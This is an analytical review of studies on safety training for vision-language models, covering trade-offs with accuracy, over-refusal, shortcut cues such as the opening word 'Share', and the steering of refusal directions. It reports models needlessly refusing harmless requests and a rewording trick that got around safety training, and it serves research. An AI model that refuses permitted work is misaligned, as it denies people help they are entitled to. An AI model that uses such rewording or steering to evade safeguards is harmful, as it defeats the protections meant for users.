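ECSO and ETA make a model safer without changing what it has learned, so they are useful to compare with VLGuard. The next table gives results for all three on individual tasks.

| Task | Original | ECSO | ETA | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cognitive inference | 61.27 | 61.02 | 60.00 | 57.64 |
| Illusions and confusing images | 60.04 | 61.21 | 61.37 | 58.65 |
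| Avoiding toxic content | 51.89 | 68.74 | 75.16 | 82.58 |
| Jailbreaks with text in an image | 56.92 | 71.42 | 86.17 | 99.50 |
| Jailbreaks with image and text | 22.41 | 57.43 | 67.50 | 99.63 |
| Jailbreaks with text | 6.25 | 48.75 | 68.75 | 93.75 |

ECSO and ETA lowered scores on these two truthfulness tasks by at most 1.3 points, and both slightly improved the score on illusions. The score for captioning images in unusual styles fell from 92.0 to 90.3 with ECSO and 89.3 with ETA. The score for recognizing private content in images stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

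This is roughly what one would expect from the design. If the check finds nothing wrong, the user gets the model's ordinary answer, so harmless requests are affected only when the check raises a false alarm. False alarms seem to have been rare here.

The gain in safety was also smaller. ECSO still failed on about half of the text jailbreaks, and ETA on almost a third. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* acknowledges that ECSO depends heavily on the language model's ability to recognize and deflect unsafe requests, and LLaVA-1.5 has little of that ability. ETA also uses a reward model, which may be why it did better. The reward model used in *ETA* has 8 billion parameters, more than the multimodal model it was protecting, although Zhang and colleagues describe the extra computation for such methods as minimal.

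### Why the second truthfulness score is doubtful

The score for misguided mistakes fell by 10.0 points under ECSO and 9.4 under ETA, about as much as under VLGuard, which is hard to explain if ECSO and ETA barely affect ordinary answers. It fell by 8.1 to 13.1 points under all eight methods, including the two meant to reduce hallucination. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that the hallucination methods had made the model easier to mislead. But it would be odd for a new vision encoder, a different way of choosing tokens and a check for harmful answers all to do similar damage. A difference in how the original model was tested could explain the drops, because it would affect all eight comparisons.

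The baseline in the 2025 comparison appears to be the 2024 result, while the results for the eight methods were new. The MultiTrust-X listing by Zhang and colleagues refers readers to the 2024 paper, *MultiTrust*, for its appendix. That paper gives the original LLaVA-1.5 a score of 26 on questions with a false statement and 59.20 on questions with a misleading picture. Together with 60.04 on illusions, these average 48.41, exactly the 2025 baseline.

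ECSO and ETA scored slightly higher than the original model on illusions, so their entire drop must come from the other two tasks, where scores fell by about 30 points combined. GPT-4 judged the answers in both of those tasks. A different version of GPT-4, or a change in how the scoring program parsed its judgments, could have lowered the scores even if the answers stayed the same.

The results on questions with a false statement look especially suspect. If the original model had scored zero on them and the same as before on the other two tasks, its average would have been 39.75, which is exactly VCD's score. This could be a coincidence, but a drop to around zero on this task would also account for most of the fall under the other methods. Such a drop could come from a scoring fault or from answers that the judge no longer accepted.

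Other scores also suggest that the baseline and the new results are not fully comparable. Averaging the three jailbreak scores in the task-level table reproduces the main comparison's figures for ECSO, ETA and VLGuard, but for the original model it gives 28.53 instead of 37.37. VCD's jailbreak score is also 28.53, so VCD may not have weakened the model's resistance at all, and the safety methods may have helped more than the main comparison suggests. On bias, the original model scored 38.49, while VCD and FARE both scored 28.75 and the two safety checks scored 29.45 and 30.72. It is hard to see why checks that make a model more cautious would lower its bias score.

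Such differences could have arisen in at least two ways. Zhang and colleagues say they assessed the methods on a subset of the tasks, which may not match the set behind the original scores. The developers of *MultiTrust* (2024) have also updated the software environment of its public code to support newer models, and they recommend an older version for replicating the paper's results more precisely.

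The inherent score is therefore the more reliable evidence of a decline, although this is an inference from the published numbers, not Zhang and colleagues' own conclusion. Its losses vary plausibly with the method, from 1.4 points for VCD and 2.2 for ECSO to about 6 for the two kinds of safety training and between 8 and 9 for the robust encoders. A faulty baseline alone could not produce those differences.

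All of the losses could still be exaggerated, since even the inherent score fell under every method. Comparing the methods with one another avoids this problem. VLGuard and SPA-VL scored about 4 points lower than ECSO, which does not change the model's weights, and the robust encoders scored 6 to 7 points lower than ECSO. On this evidence, safety training lowered LLaVA-1.5's inherent score by roughly 4 to 6 points, and a robust encoder lowered it by roughly 6 to 9. Each method has only one score, with no margin of error, so the 0.1-point gap between VLGuard and SPA-VL is no reason to prefer either.

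## Changing the amount, content and mix of refusal data

Zhang and colleagues followed their comparison of eight methods with smaller experiments on safety training. They trained LLaVA-1.5 repeatedly, varying the choice and number of safety examples, the amount of ordinary data mixed in, or the training objective. Leaving out the ordinary data reduced accuracy the most. Without any, the score for advanced inference fell from 61.27 to 50.79. With 8,000 ordinary examples, the score was 59.10, and larger amounts did not raise it further. Two other studies from 2025 found that a model trained on refusals partly learns to refuse requests of a certain style, whether or not they are harmful.

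In most of the MultiTrust-X runs, the model went through the data three times in batches of 128 examples, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Besides the safety data, the training set included 5,000 random examples from LLaVA-1.5's original visual training, except in runs that tested different amounts of this ordinary data.

### Refusals compared with other safe answers

In one pair of runs, Zhang and colleagues compared 2,000 examples from VLGuard with 2,000 from SPA-VL. They used only the preferred answer from each SPA-VL answer pair. These answers are often not plain refusals, unlike VLGuard's responses to harmful requests. Higher scores are better for every task below.

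| Task | VLGuard | SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 67.26 | 76.75 |
| Avoiding toxic content | 82.68 | 75.39 |
| Jailbreaks with text in an image | 99.50 | 91.00 |
| Jailbreaks with image and text | 99.63 | 57.50 |
| Jailbreaks with text | 93.75 | 91.25 |
| Not agreeing with stereotypes | 91.27 | 76.59 |
| Declining to state a preference | 100.0 | 4.17 |
| Protecting private details in images | 82.82 | 14.11 |

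The model trained on VLGuard did best on everything except identifying risks, which requires saying which objects in a picture could be dangerous and how. For example, if a user asks what in the kitchen photograph could hurt a small child, the useful answer is the knife. Zhang and colleagues report that the model often began its answers with "I'm sorry" even on low-risk requests like these.

Most of the other tasks reward refusing, so VLGuard's wins on them are weak evidence that the model can tell when a refusal is needed. The 9.5-point gap on identifying risks is a better sign of the downside. But Zhang and colleagues gave no score for the original model on this task, so VLGuard may have lowered the score, SPA-VL may have raised it, or both. The comparison also included no truthfulness task.

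### More safety examples

To vary the amount, Zhang and colleagues used 200, 1,000 and 5,000 of the preferred answers from SPA-VL.

| Task | Original | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cognitive inference | 61.27 | 59.25 | 59.13 | 58.96 |
| Illusions and confusing images | 60.04 | 61.61 | 59.81 | 56.35 |
| Identifying risks | – | 71.59 | 73.25 | 67.00 |
| Avoiding toxic content | 51.89 | 64.21 | 77.68 | 81.85 |
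| Jailbreaks with text in an image | 56.92 | 75.42 | 85.67 | 90.92 |
| Jailbreaks with image and text | 22.41 | 33.28 | 36.92 | 50.81 |
| Jailbreaks with text | 6.25 | 25.00 | 88.75 | 96.25 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more safety data makes a model safer but eventually less truthful. The gain in safety is clear. The evidence for the loss of truthfulness comes mainly from illusions and confusing images, where the score fell by more than 5 points between 200 and 5,000 safety examples. The score for advanced inference dropped by 2 points with the first 200 examples and then hardly changed as the number grew to 5,000.

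The run with 2,000 SPA-VL examples shows roughly how noisy these scores are. It used the same settings as the runs with 1,000 and 5,000 examples, so its scores should lie between theirs. Instead, it scored higher than both on identifying risks (by 3.5 points) and on jailbreaks with image and text (by 6.7), and lower than both on avoiding toxic content (by 2.3). With one run per setting, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

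The ordinary data stayed at 5,000 examples, so the share of safety data rose from 4% to 50% as its amount grew, and the experiment can't show whether the amount or the share caused the decline. *DataRx* (2026) reports a similar pattern for over-refusal in text-only models. Among versions of three models trained on school mathematics problems and safety data, the safer ones generally refused more harmless XSTest questions too. With one safety dataset, a few examples brought most of the benefit, and adding more sometimes made the model less safe.

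SPA-VL got a different result from preference training, using DPO to train LLaVA-1.5 on 100 to 90,000 preference pairs. The share of harmful text requests that the model answered fell from 98% to zero, and its helpfulness score on ordinary requests, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 51 to 70. These results are compatible with the decline on confusing images, because a judge may prefer fuller, more polite replies even if the model has become no better at reading pictures.

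### Mixing in ordinary data

In the next experiment, the 2,000-image VLGuard set stayed the same and the number of ordinary examples varied from zero to 15,000. Each run started again from the original LLaVA-1.5, so the ordinary data prevented a loss instead of repairing one. The share of the loss that *n* ordinary examples prevented is

$$\frac{s_n - s_0}{s_{\text{original}} - s_0}$$

where $s_n$ is the score with *n* ordinary examples. For advanced inference, VLGuard alone cost 61.27 − 50.79 = 10.48 points. With 8,000 ordinary examples the score was 59.10, which is 8.31 points higher than with none, and 8.31 / 10.48 is about 79%.

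For illusions and confusing images, VLGuard alone lowered the score by 8.10 points, from 60.04 to 51.94. The same 8,000 examples raised it to 57.42, recovering 5.48 points, or 68% of the loss.

| Ordinary examples | Advanced inference | Loss prevented | Confusing images | Loss prevented | Jailbreaks with image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.27 | – | 60.04 | – | 22.41 |
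| 0 | 50.79 | 0% | 51.94 | 0% | 100.00 |
| 2,000 | 56.61 | 56% | 58.62 | 82% | 99.90 |
| 5,000 | 57.64 | 65% | 58.65 | 83% | 99.63 |
| 8,000 | 59.10 | 79% | 57.42 | 68% | 99.90 |
| 10,000 | 58.25 | 71% | 56.49 | 56% | 99.80 |
| 15,000 | 58.03 | 69% | 59.38 | 92% | 99.80 |

The first 2,000 examples produced most of the benefit. After that, scores on advanced inference rose a little and fell back, while scores on confusing images fell and then rose with no clear trend. The best figure in each column (79% and 92%) is partly luck. Averaged over the five mixes, ordinary data prevented about 68% of the loss on advanced inference and 76% on confusing images.

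Cutting refusals from roughly two thirds of the training examples to about one ninth barely reduced safety, and the model still resisted more than 99% of jailbreaks with image and text. The trade-off was greater in a text-only study, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. A larger share of general data protected general ability but reduced the gain in safety.

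Zhang and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that mixing in ordinary data cannot fully solve the problem. They may be right, but refusals may not be the cause of the gap. The run with only 200 SPA-VL examples, few of them likely to be refusals, scored 59.25 on advanced inference, almost the same as the best VLGuard mix. The original score of 61.27 isn't obviously too high, since ECSO, which leaves most ordinary answers unchanged, scored 61.02. Any further training on these data may lower the score by about two points. A run on ordinary data alone would have tested this.

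The kind of harmless data used in training also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* studies tasks in which a model marks an object or person in a picture with a point or a box. Some requests are harmful, such as asking which group of people in a street scene uses drugs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,548 ordinary marking tasks, a small number of refusals, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. One of these look-alike requests says which person in a picture holds a doctorate, then asks the model to mark the researcher. When the researchers removed the look-alike requests but kept the ordinary tasks, the model refused every harmless marking request in the bias test, up from 1.3% with the full mix.

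This may explain why more ordinary data stopped helping in MultiTrust-X. Training a model to answer questions about the colours in random photographs, for example, teaches it little about how to respond to harmless questions that sound like the ones it has learned to refuse.

### Imitation compared with preference training

Zhang and colleagues also compared SFT with DPO, both on SPA-VL. The SFT model saw only the preferred answers.

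| Task | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Basic world understanding | 73.03 | 71.10 |
| Advanced cognitive inference | 52.89 | 54.68 |
| Image questions with extra instructions | 14.00 | 6.75 |
| Jailbreaks with text in an image | 97.58 | 85.08 |
| Jailbreaks with image and text | 77.87 | 51.06 |
| Jailbreaks with text | 100.00 | 97.50 |
| Protecting private details in images | 97.95 | 76.41 |
| Protecting private details from earlier in a conversation | 100.00 | 10.33 |

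DPO was clearly safer. Zhang and colleagues add that it preserves general ability better, but this is less certain. It scored higher on two of the three truthfulness tasks and lower on the third, and it led by less than 2 points on basic understanding and advanced inference. Its lead was larger on questions with extra instructions, but both models scored very low there, which may be due to the form of the answers.

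The SFT and DPO models differ in more than their training objective. Zhang and colleagues trained the SFT model themselves, with one pass through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but used a DPO model that the SPA-VL team had already trained. The safest DPO model in the SPA-VL paper used about 30,000 of the 93,258 training pairs, so the SFT and DPO models may have been trained on different amounts of data. A fair test would train both from the same starting model on the same examples and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

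DPO's advantage in safety may arise because SFT copies all the preferred answers, including the unsafe ones, whereas DPO can learn which answer in a pair is safer even if neither is ideal. When Zhang and colleagues ran a safety classifier over SPA-VL, it flagged 11.7% of the preferred answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe.

Another of their experiments supports this. They used DPO to train models on about 10,000 answer pairs each, varying which models the answers came from. When both answers in every pair came from the three safest models, the trained model still complied with 32.5% of harmful text requests. When the answers came from all twelve models, safe and unsafe, the figure was 0.6%. DPO seems to need some bad answers in its training pairs.

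Preference training can still cause over-refusal. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) tested several sets of safety preference pairs on Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, and found that training on them can make these newer models refuse more harmless requests. Its own dataset gave higher safety scores and fewer needless refusals than the others it tested, so the choice of pairs matters as well as the training objective.

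### Refusals attached to harmless questions

If a model learned from VLGuard what makes a request harmful, the harmful images and careful explanations should matter. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* by altering one feature of VLGuard at a time. They also built a dataset with nothing harmful in it by taking 2,000 conversations about medical images, picking one harmless question from each, and replacing the answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request".

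The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, in percent. The fine-tuning data for every version except "VLGuard alone" also included 5,000 ordinary examples. The harmful image requests come from MM-SafetyBench, a standard test. The last two columns use the text questions from XSTest.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful image requests answered | Harmless text questions answered | Harmful text questions declined |
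|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.37 | 92.0 | 75.5 |
| VLGuard | 0.18 | 77.2 | 96.5 |
| Without VLGuard's harmless questions | 0.18 | 76.8 | 96.0 |
| With random harmless images | 0.18 | 79.2 | 93.0 |
| With one fixed refusal sentence | 0.12 | 70.8 | 99.0 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.05 | 52.0 | 99.0 |
| Refusals of harmless medical questions | 5.60 | 90.4 | 82.0 |

The harmful images and the reasons given in the refusals made little difference to this model's safety. Removing the harmless questions also changed little, so the model did not need training on both a harmless and a harmful request about the same image. Removing the ordinary data had a much larger effect, as Zong and colleagues had also found.

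The medical refusals made the model decline about 94% of the harmful image requests, although this training included no harmful requests. Its VizWiz score rose from 55.1 to 55.9. Wang and colleagues infer that LLaVA-1.5 could already recognize harmful requests before this training. Its visual training contained almost no refusals, so it learned to answer everything that came with an image, and a few thousand refusals were enough to undo that. They point out that refusals made up 29% of the examples, so a model that had learned to refuse at random would have declined about 29% of all requests, harmful or not, and its visual scores would have dropped by 15 to 20%.

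The argument rules out random refusal, but not refusal based on the form of a request. MM-SafetyBench contains only harmful requests, and they don't look much like the short questions in VizWiz. A model that refused long instructions and answered short questions would get similar scores without recognizing any harm. Testing harmless requests in the style of MM-SafetyBench would help to show whether the model recognizes harm or only responds to form.

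Some of Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that style plays a part. On 1,000 harmless requests from MMInstruct, a broad collection of image tasks, the model trained with medical refusals declined 11.6% and its 13-billion-parameter version declined 14.1%, while the VLGuard model declined 1.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to refuse to describe images because many of the medical questions had asked for descriptions.

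The content of the safety data also matters more when refusals are a small share of the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed refusals of harmless questions into the original visual training of LLaVA-1.5, at 2% and 5% of the data. At 2%, this was about 13,000 examples, over six times the number in their fine-tuning set. The model still answered about 60% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench and over 99% of those in FigStep. Zong and colleagues found that VLGuard reduced the share of FigStep requests answered to zero when it made up only 0.3% of the data. Refusals of any kind can apparently change a model's behaviour if they make up enough of the data, but a small share has to be about harmful requests.

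Finally, the ordinary data may have to suit the model. Wang and colleagues used the same 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training for two other models whose own training data were not public. With the medical refusals, VizWiz scores fell from 66.2 to 47.9 for Yi-VL-6B and from 65.0 to 55.5 for a version of LLaVA-NeXT. With VLGuard instead of the medical refusals, both models' scores still fell by between 7 and 12 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in ordinary data caused these drops, but they did not test this.

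### An opening word that triggers refusals

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a much simpler cue in VLGuard, the first word of the request. More than 80% of the harmless questions start with the same common question word, and every request that starts with "share" is harmful. A model can therefore do fairly well in training by reading only the first word.

To test whether models do this, they rewrote VLGuard's harmless test questions to begin with "Share". For the earlier example of a woman listening to a musician, a rewritten question might be "Share what her expression suggests". The picture stays the same, and the question's meaning barely changes.

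| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Harmless questions declined | After rewording | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36% | 0.36% | 78.5 | 58.2 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 4.48% | 91.76% | 78.2 | 57.8 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 2.69% | 90.83% | 78.0 | 57.7 |

The new wording did not affect the original model, so the word "Share" does not by itself cause refusals. After training on VLGuard, the new wording made the model refuse nine out of ten harmless questions. Results for the 13-billion-parameter model were similar. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Share" with a blank placeholder in the reworded questions and changed nothing else, the probability of a refusal dropped.

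The same shortcut makes the models less safe than they seem. With VLGuard mixed in, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.23% of the harmful requests in VLGuard's test set, but to 24.66% after an equally small change in wording.

Preference training on SPA-VL also taught a model to associate an opening word with refusal, in this case "What". Chen and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards preferred answers. It refused 39% of SPA-VL's harmless questions as written and 79% when they were changed to begin with "What", which is a very common opening in the training data. The word that triggers refusals thus depends on the dataset, and training on pairs of good and bad answers doesn't prevent a model from learning the association.

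The 92% doesn't estimate how often users would be refused, because few people begin a question about a photograph with "Share". But needless refusals were also common without any rewording. On SPA-VL's harmless questions, the model with VLGuard mixed in refused 69%, compared with 15% for the original. Some of those questions touch on sensitive subjects, which may be why even the original refused a few. Scores on VQAv2 and TextVQA, two standard visual benchmarks, moved by less than half a point, so they again didn't reflect the increase in refusals.

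### Does a changed response explain the lost accuracy?

A model that over-refuses can very probably still see what is in the image. Rewording a question doesn't change the photograph or its features, so a model that answers one version and refuses the other has not lost the ability to see. The medical refusals also support this, since they contain nothing that would make a model worse at recognizing objects.

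The cause of the lost points on truthfulness tasks is harder to identify. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder normally stays frozen during safety training, so the loss has to arise later in the model. Zhang and colleagues found that training on VLGuard alone lowered the model's basic world understanding score only from 66.9 to 66.05, but lowered its advanced inference score by more than 10 points. The model could still recognize objects and scenes about as well as before. Mixing in 2,000 ordinary examples from its earlier training prevented most of the damage. So few examples could hardly have taught it to reason from scratch, but they may have kept it giving the kind of answer the benchmark accepts.

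Refusals may account for only part of this. SPA-VL contains fewer plain refusals than VLGuard, but the two SPA-VL models in the comparison of SFT and DPO scored 54.68 and 52.89 on advanced inference, not far above the 50.79 for VLGuard alone. As far as the published settings show, none of these three runs included ordinary data. With 5,000 ordinary examples, VLGuard scored 57.64 and the largest SPA-VL set 58.96. On this task, including ordinary data seems to matter more than the number of refusals.

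That fits a broad version of the changed-response explanation, in which a model also loses points for giving long answers or answers in the wrong form. SPA-VL's preferred answers are long, which could encourage this. A real decline in reasoning would also fit, and the published total scores are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

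## Whether refusal hides an answer or removes the knowledge behind it

A model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models the same image questions with and without an instruction to be cautious. When told to be cautious, one model declined between 28% and 56% of questions that it had always answered without the instruction. Weakening a refusal signal inside that model brought back many correct answers and many wrong ones. A second study, on a text-only model, found that making answers more truthful weakened refusal, and that truthfulness and refusal partly depend on the same components.

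### The same questions with a cautious instruction

The three models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6 (the 7-billion-parameter successor to LLaVA-1.5) and Phi-3-Vision, a small model from Microsoft. Gupta and Chakraborty drew 2,000 random questions from each of VQAv2, POPE and GQA, a benchmark about objects in photographs and how they relate. The ordinary instruction was to give a concise answer based on the image. Under the cautious one, the model was to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible, and otherwise to reply that it could not determine the answer. The weights, images and questions were the same under both instructions.

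The table shows the percentage of questions that each model declined, first with the ordinary instruction and then with the cautious one.

| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0 → 32 | 0 → 28 | 0 → 56 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44 | 4 → 40 | 6 → 36 |

Some of the declined questions look easy. Qwen3-VL normally answered that a bus was on the street, but with the cautious instruction it replied "Not visible". When LLaVA-1.6 was asked whether the animals in a photograph could be sheared, it evidently recognized them, since it replied that there were two elephants in the zoo, but it added that they were not visible in the photo.

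The 56% on POPE is probably too high. A program counted any response containing a phrase such as "cannot determine", "sorry" or "not visible" as an abstention. Asked whether an image contained a car, Qwen3-VL said "No" with the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" with the cautious one. These are arguably the same answer, but the program counted the second as an abstention. Since half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, this could account for a large part of the 56%. It can't explain every case, because the model also replied "Not visible" about a fork that it had previously said was there.

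The rates also depend on how the instruction is worded. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) let small models decline questions about pictures in fog and under water. In thick fog, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 85% of questions when it could answer that the image was too unclear, but only 53% when it could answer "I don't know". The wording made almost no difference for two other models. Testing a model with one cautious instruction therefore can't show how cautious it is in general.

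### How much the image influences a response

Gupta and Chakraborty wanted to know whether a model still uses the image when it declines. They took the first token of each response and measured how much its logit, or raw score, changed when they heavily blurred the picture. At layer *l* of the language model, the visual influence score is

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$$

where $z_l^{\text{clean}}$ is the token's logit with the original image and $z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$ is the logit of the same token with the blurred one. For the kitchen photograph, suppose "Paprika" has a logit of 12 with the clear image and 7 with the blurred one. The score is 5, so the image contributes a lot to that answer.

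In all three models, the score stayed above zero throughout the layers even when the model declined. Gupta and Chakraborty concluded that the models had not lost access to the visual evidence. But when a model declines, its first token begins the refusal. If it answers the jar question with "Not visible", the score measures how much the image affects the token "Not". It doesn't show whether the model could have produced "Paprika". A more direct test would follow the logit of "Paprika" while the model declines.

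The influence was not fully preserved either. In Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6, it weakened in the deeper layers when the model declined to answer, but in Phi-3-Vision it changed across layers in a similar way whether or not the model answered.

There is stronger reason to think the visual information is still there, because the picture's features are the same whatever the instruction says, as with the reworded VLGuard questions. Any difference in the response must therefore arise in the language model.

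Gupta and Chakraborty also tested whether the models declined because they were uncertain. They measured how evenly each model spread probability over possible next tokens, and the gap between the top two tokens. Both measures were similar for answered and declined questions, which they took as evidence that uncertainty alone doesn't explain abstention. The same problem applies here, since a model can assign a high probability to "Not" as the first word because it is uncertain what the label says.

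### The refusal direction

Inside the language model, each layer represents its current state as a long list of numbers, its activations. Gupta and Chakraborty recorded these at the first token of each response under the cautious instruction, then averaged them separately over declined and answered questions. The refusal direction at layer *l* is the difference:

$$r_l = \mu_l^{\text{abstain}} - \mu_l^{\text{answer}}$$

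Projecting a new set of activations onto this direction gives a number that is higher when the activations resemble those of a model about to refuse.

In Qwen3-VL, the cautious instruction moved declined questions steadily along the refusal direction from the middle layers onward, while answered questions stayed near their usual position. LLaVA-1.6 showed the same pattern more weakly. In Phi-3-Vision, declined and answered questions largely overlapped at every layer, although the model declined more than a third of the questions on every benchmark. A single direction seems to describe abstention well in Qwen3-VL but poorly in Phi-3-Vision.

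Even if the separation were clear, the direction could partly reflect difficulty or wording, because declined questions may be harder on average and their responses begin with different words. Changing the activations and observing the effect on the answers is a better test of what the direction represents.

### What came back when the signal was weaker

Gupta and Chakraborty next weakened or strengthened the refusal signal while the models answered under the cautious instruction. The table gives the percentage of responses that were correct, declined or incorrect before and after they weakened the signal.

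| Model and benchmark | Correct | Declined | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQAv2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| LLaVA-1.6, VQAv2 | 78 → 81 | 13 → 9 | 9 → 10 |
| LLaVA-1.6, GQA | 73 → 75 | 3 → 1 | 24 → 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6, POPE | 81 → 86 | 4 → 1 | 14 → 13 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQAv2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
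| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

(The POPE figures for Qwen3-VL after weakening add up to 102.)

Abstention fell in every row, so the signal does affect whether a model answers. To see whether the recovered answers were any good, divide the rise in correct answers by the combined rise in correct and incorrect ones:

$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{correct}}{\Delta\,\text{correct} + \Delta\,\text{incorrect}}$$

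For Qwen3-VL on VQAv2, correct answers rose by 18 points and incorrect ones by 5, so about 78% of the recovered answers were right. VQAv2 includes many open-ended questions that are rarely answered correctly by guessing, so the model must have had usable information about most of these pictures.

On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30, so 47% of the additional answers were right, about the same as guessing yes or no. On GQA, 43% were right, which is harder to interpret because the questions vary in how easy they are to guess.

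At first sight, abstention hid knowledge on VQAv2 but was mostly justified on POPE. Gupta and Chakraborty emphasize the recovered answers and describe the rise in hallucination as modest compared with the drop in abstention. This description is fair for VQAv2 but not for POPE, where the share of wrong answers rose from 3% to 33%.

The calculation also assumes that weakening the signal doesn't change the other answers, but in Phi-3-Vision it did. Correct answers on POPE rose by 30 points while abstention fell by only 26 and wrong answers fell by 4, so some answers must have changed from wrong to right. Strengthening the signal in the same model lowered its correct answers on VQAv2 from 34% to 20% and raised its wrong ones from 22% to 30%, so it interfered with answering as well as causing more refusals. Gupta and Chakraborty say that they estimated the directions once, from Qwen3-VL on VQAv2,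 but don't make clear whether they estimated separate directions for the other models. Different models' activations don't share coordinates, so a direction taken from another model could have unpredictable effects.

Strengthening the signal in Qwen3-VL made the model decline another 13% of the questions on VQAv2. It had been answering 12% of the questions correctly and 1% incorrectly within that group. Since 93% of all its answers had been right, declining a random selection of the questions it had answered would have given the same split. On GQA, the model lost correct answers to 8% of the questions and incorrect answers to 3%, which also matches a random selection. In this model, strengthening the signal seems to make answering less likely regardless of whether the answer would be right.

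Changes in later layers had much more effect than changes in early ones. Gupta and Chakraborty infer that abstention is mainly determined in the later layers. However, these layers are also closest to the output, so changing them affects the first word more directly, wherever abstention is determined.

### How many declined questions the model could answer

A simpler way to estimate hidden knowledge is to measure the model's accuracy with the ordinary instruction, under which Qwen3-VL never declined to answer. Gupta and Chakraborty report abstention rates for that condition but not accuracy. Other studies give approximate accuracy figures, but they use different prompts and samples.

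*Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports 80% on VQAv2 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) reports 69% on one set of GQA questions and 76% on another for the 8-billion-parameter version. *SAVAA* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on POPE is 93% when the absent objects in the questions are random and 88% when they are common ones.

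If caution changes only which questions the model answers, the drop in its correct answers equals the number of declined questions it would normally get right. On VQAv2, the model declined 32% of questions and its correct answers fell from 80% to 63% of all questions, a drop of 17 points. On that assumption, it would normally get 53% of the declined questions right (17/32).

| Benchmark | Usual accuracy | Correct with caution | Declined | Declined questions it would usually get right |
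|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 80 | 63 | 32 | 53% |
| GQA | 69–76 | 53 | 28 | 57–81% |
| POPE | 88–93 | 41 | 56 | 85–93% |

On VQAv2, the estimate fits the intervention well, since weakening the signal brought back 18 points of correct answers. The estimate also shows that the model's caution was somewhat selective. Roughly half of its abstentions hid a correct answer and the other half avoided a wrong one, whereas the model was right on 93% of the questions it still answered.

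By this estimate, the model can usually answer about nine in ten POPE questions, so its abstentions there were not warranted. The estimate is probably a little high, since it leaves out POPE's third set of questions, which *ESC* (2026) describes as the hardest. Even so, the final accuracy of 68% is far below the model's normal accuracy. Weakening the signal stopped the model from declining to answer but did not restore its usual answers.

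The phrase "Not visible" may explain this. If the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL partly represents an object's absence from the picture, weakening it would push the model towards "yes" and make it report objects that aren't there. This is speculative, but counting the errors on present and absent objects separately would be an easy check. If it is right, the intervention damaged information that the model needed for POPE, and the result, which resembles guessing, is weak evidence of what the model knew when it declined.

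### An instruction is not refusal training

These results show that a model can stop giving correct answers while it still has the information to produce them, but they don't show that refusal training works the same way. Here the model declined because a prompt explicitly asked it to do so unless the evidence was clear, an instruction it only partly followed. Removing the prompt restored its ordinary behaviour. Refusal training changes the weights, so it could also weaken the knowledge or reasoning behind an answer.

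Zhang and colleagues proposed that safety training lowers truthfulness scores by changing how the model responds. The experiment does show that such a change is enough to cause a large drop. Abstention alone lowered Qwen3-VL's VQAv2 score from around 80 to 63, a bigger drop than any that Zhang and colleagues recorded for LLaVA-1.5 on their truthfulness tasks. One could test their explanation by measuring the correct answer's probability in LLaVA-1.5, before and after training on VLGuard, on the questions that it starts to decline. If the correct answer were still the most likely response other than a refusal, the training would mostly have hidden it.

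There is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information that its response doesn't reflect, though the best example involves the opposite mistake, in which a model answers a question that the picture can't settle. To study this, He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a benchmark of 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. They removed questions whose wording revealed whether they could be answered.

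On average, eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When He and Chen asked outright whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a simple projection of the activations before an ordinary answer also distinguished the two kinds of question. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. He and Chen suspect that ordinary training rewards producing an answer so strongly that this information has little effect on the response. Wang and colleagues found almost no refusals in LLaVA-1.5's visual training, which fits that account.

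Like the cautious instruction, asking outright led the models to decline more of the questions they should decline, but also many they could answer. The open models rejected 23% of the answerable questions and the closed models 32%, compared with almost none when they simply answered.

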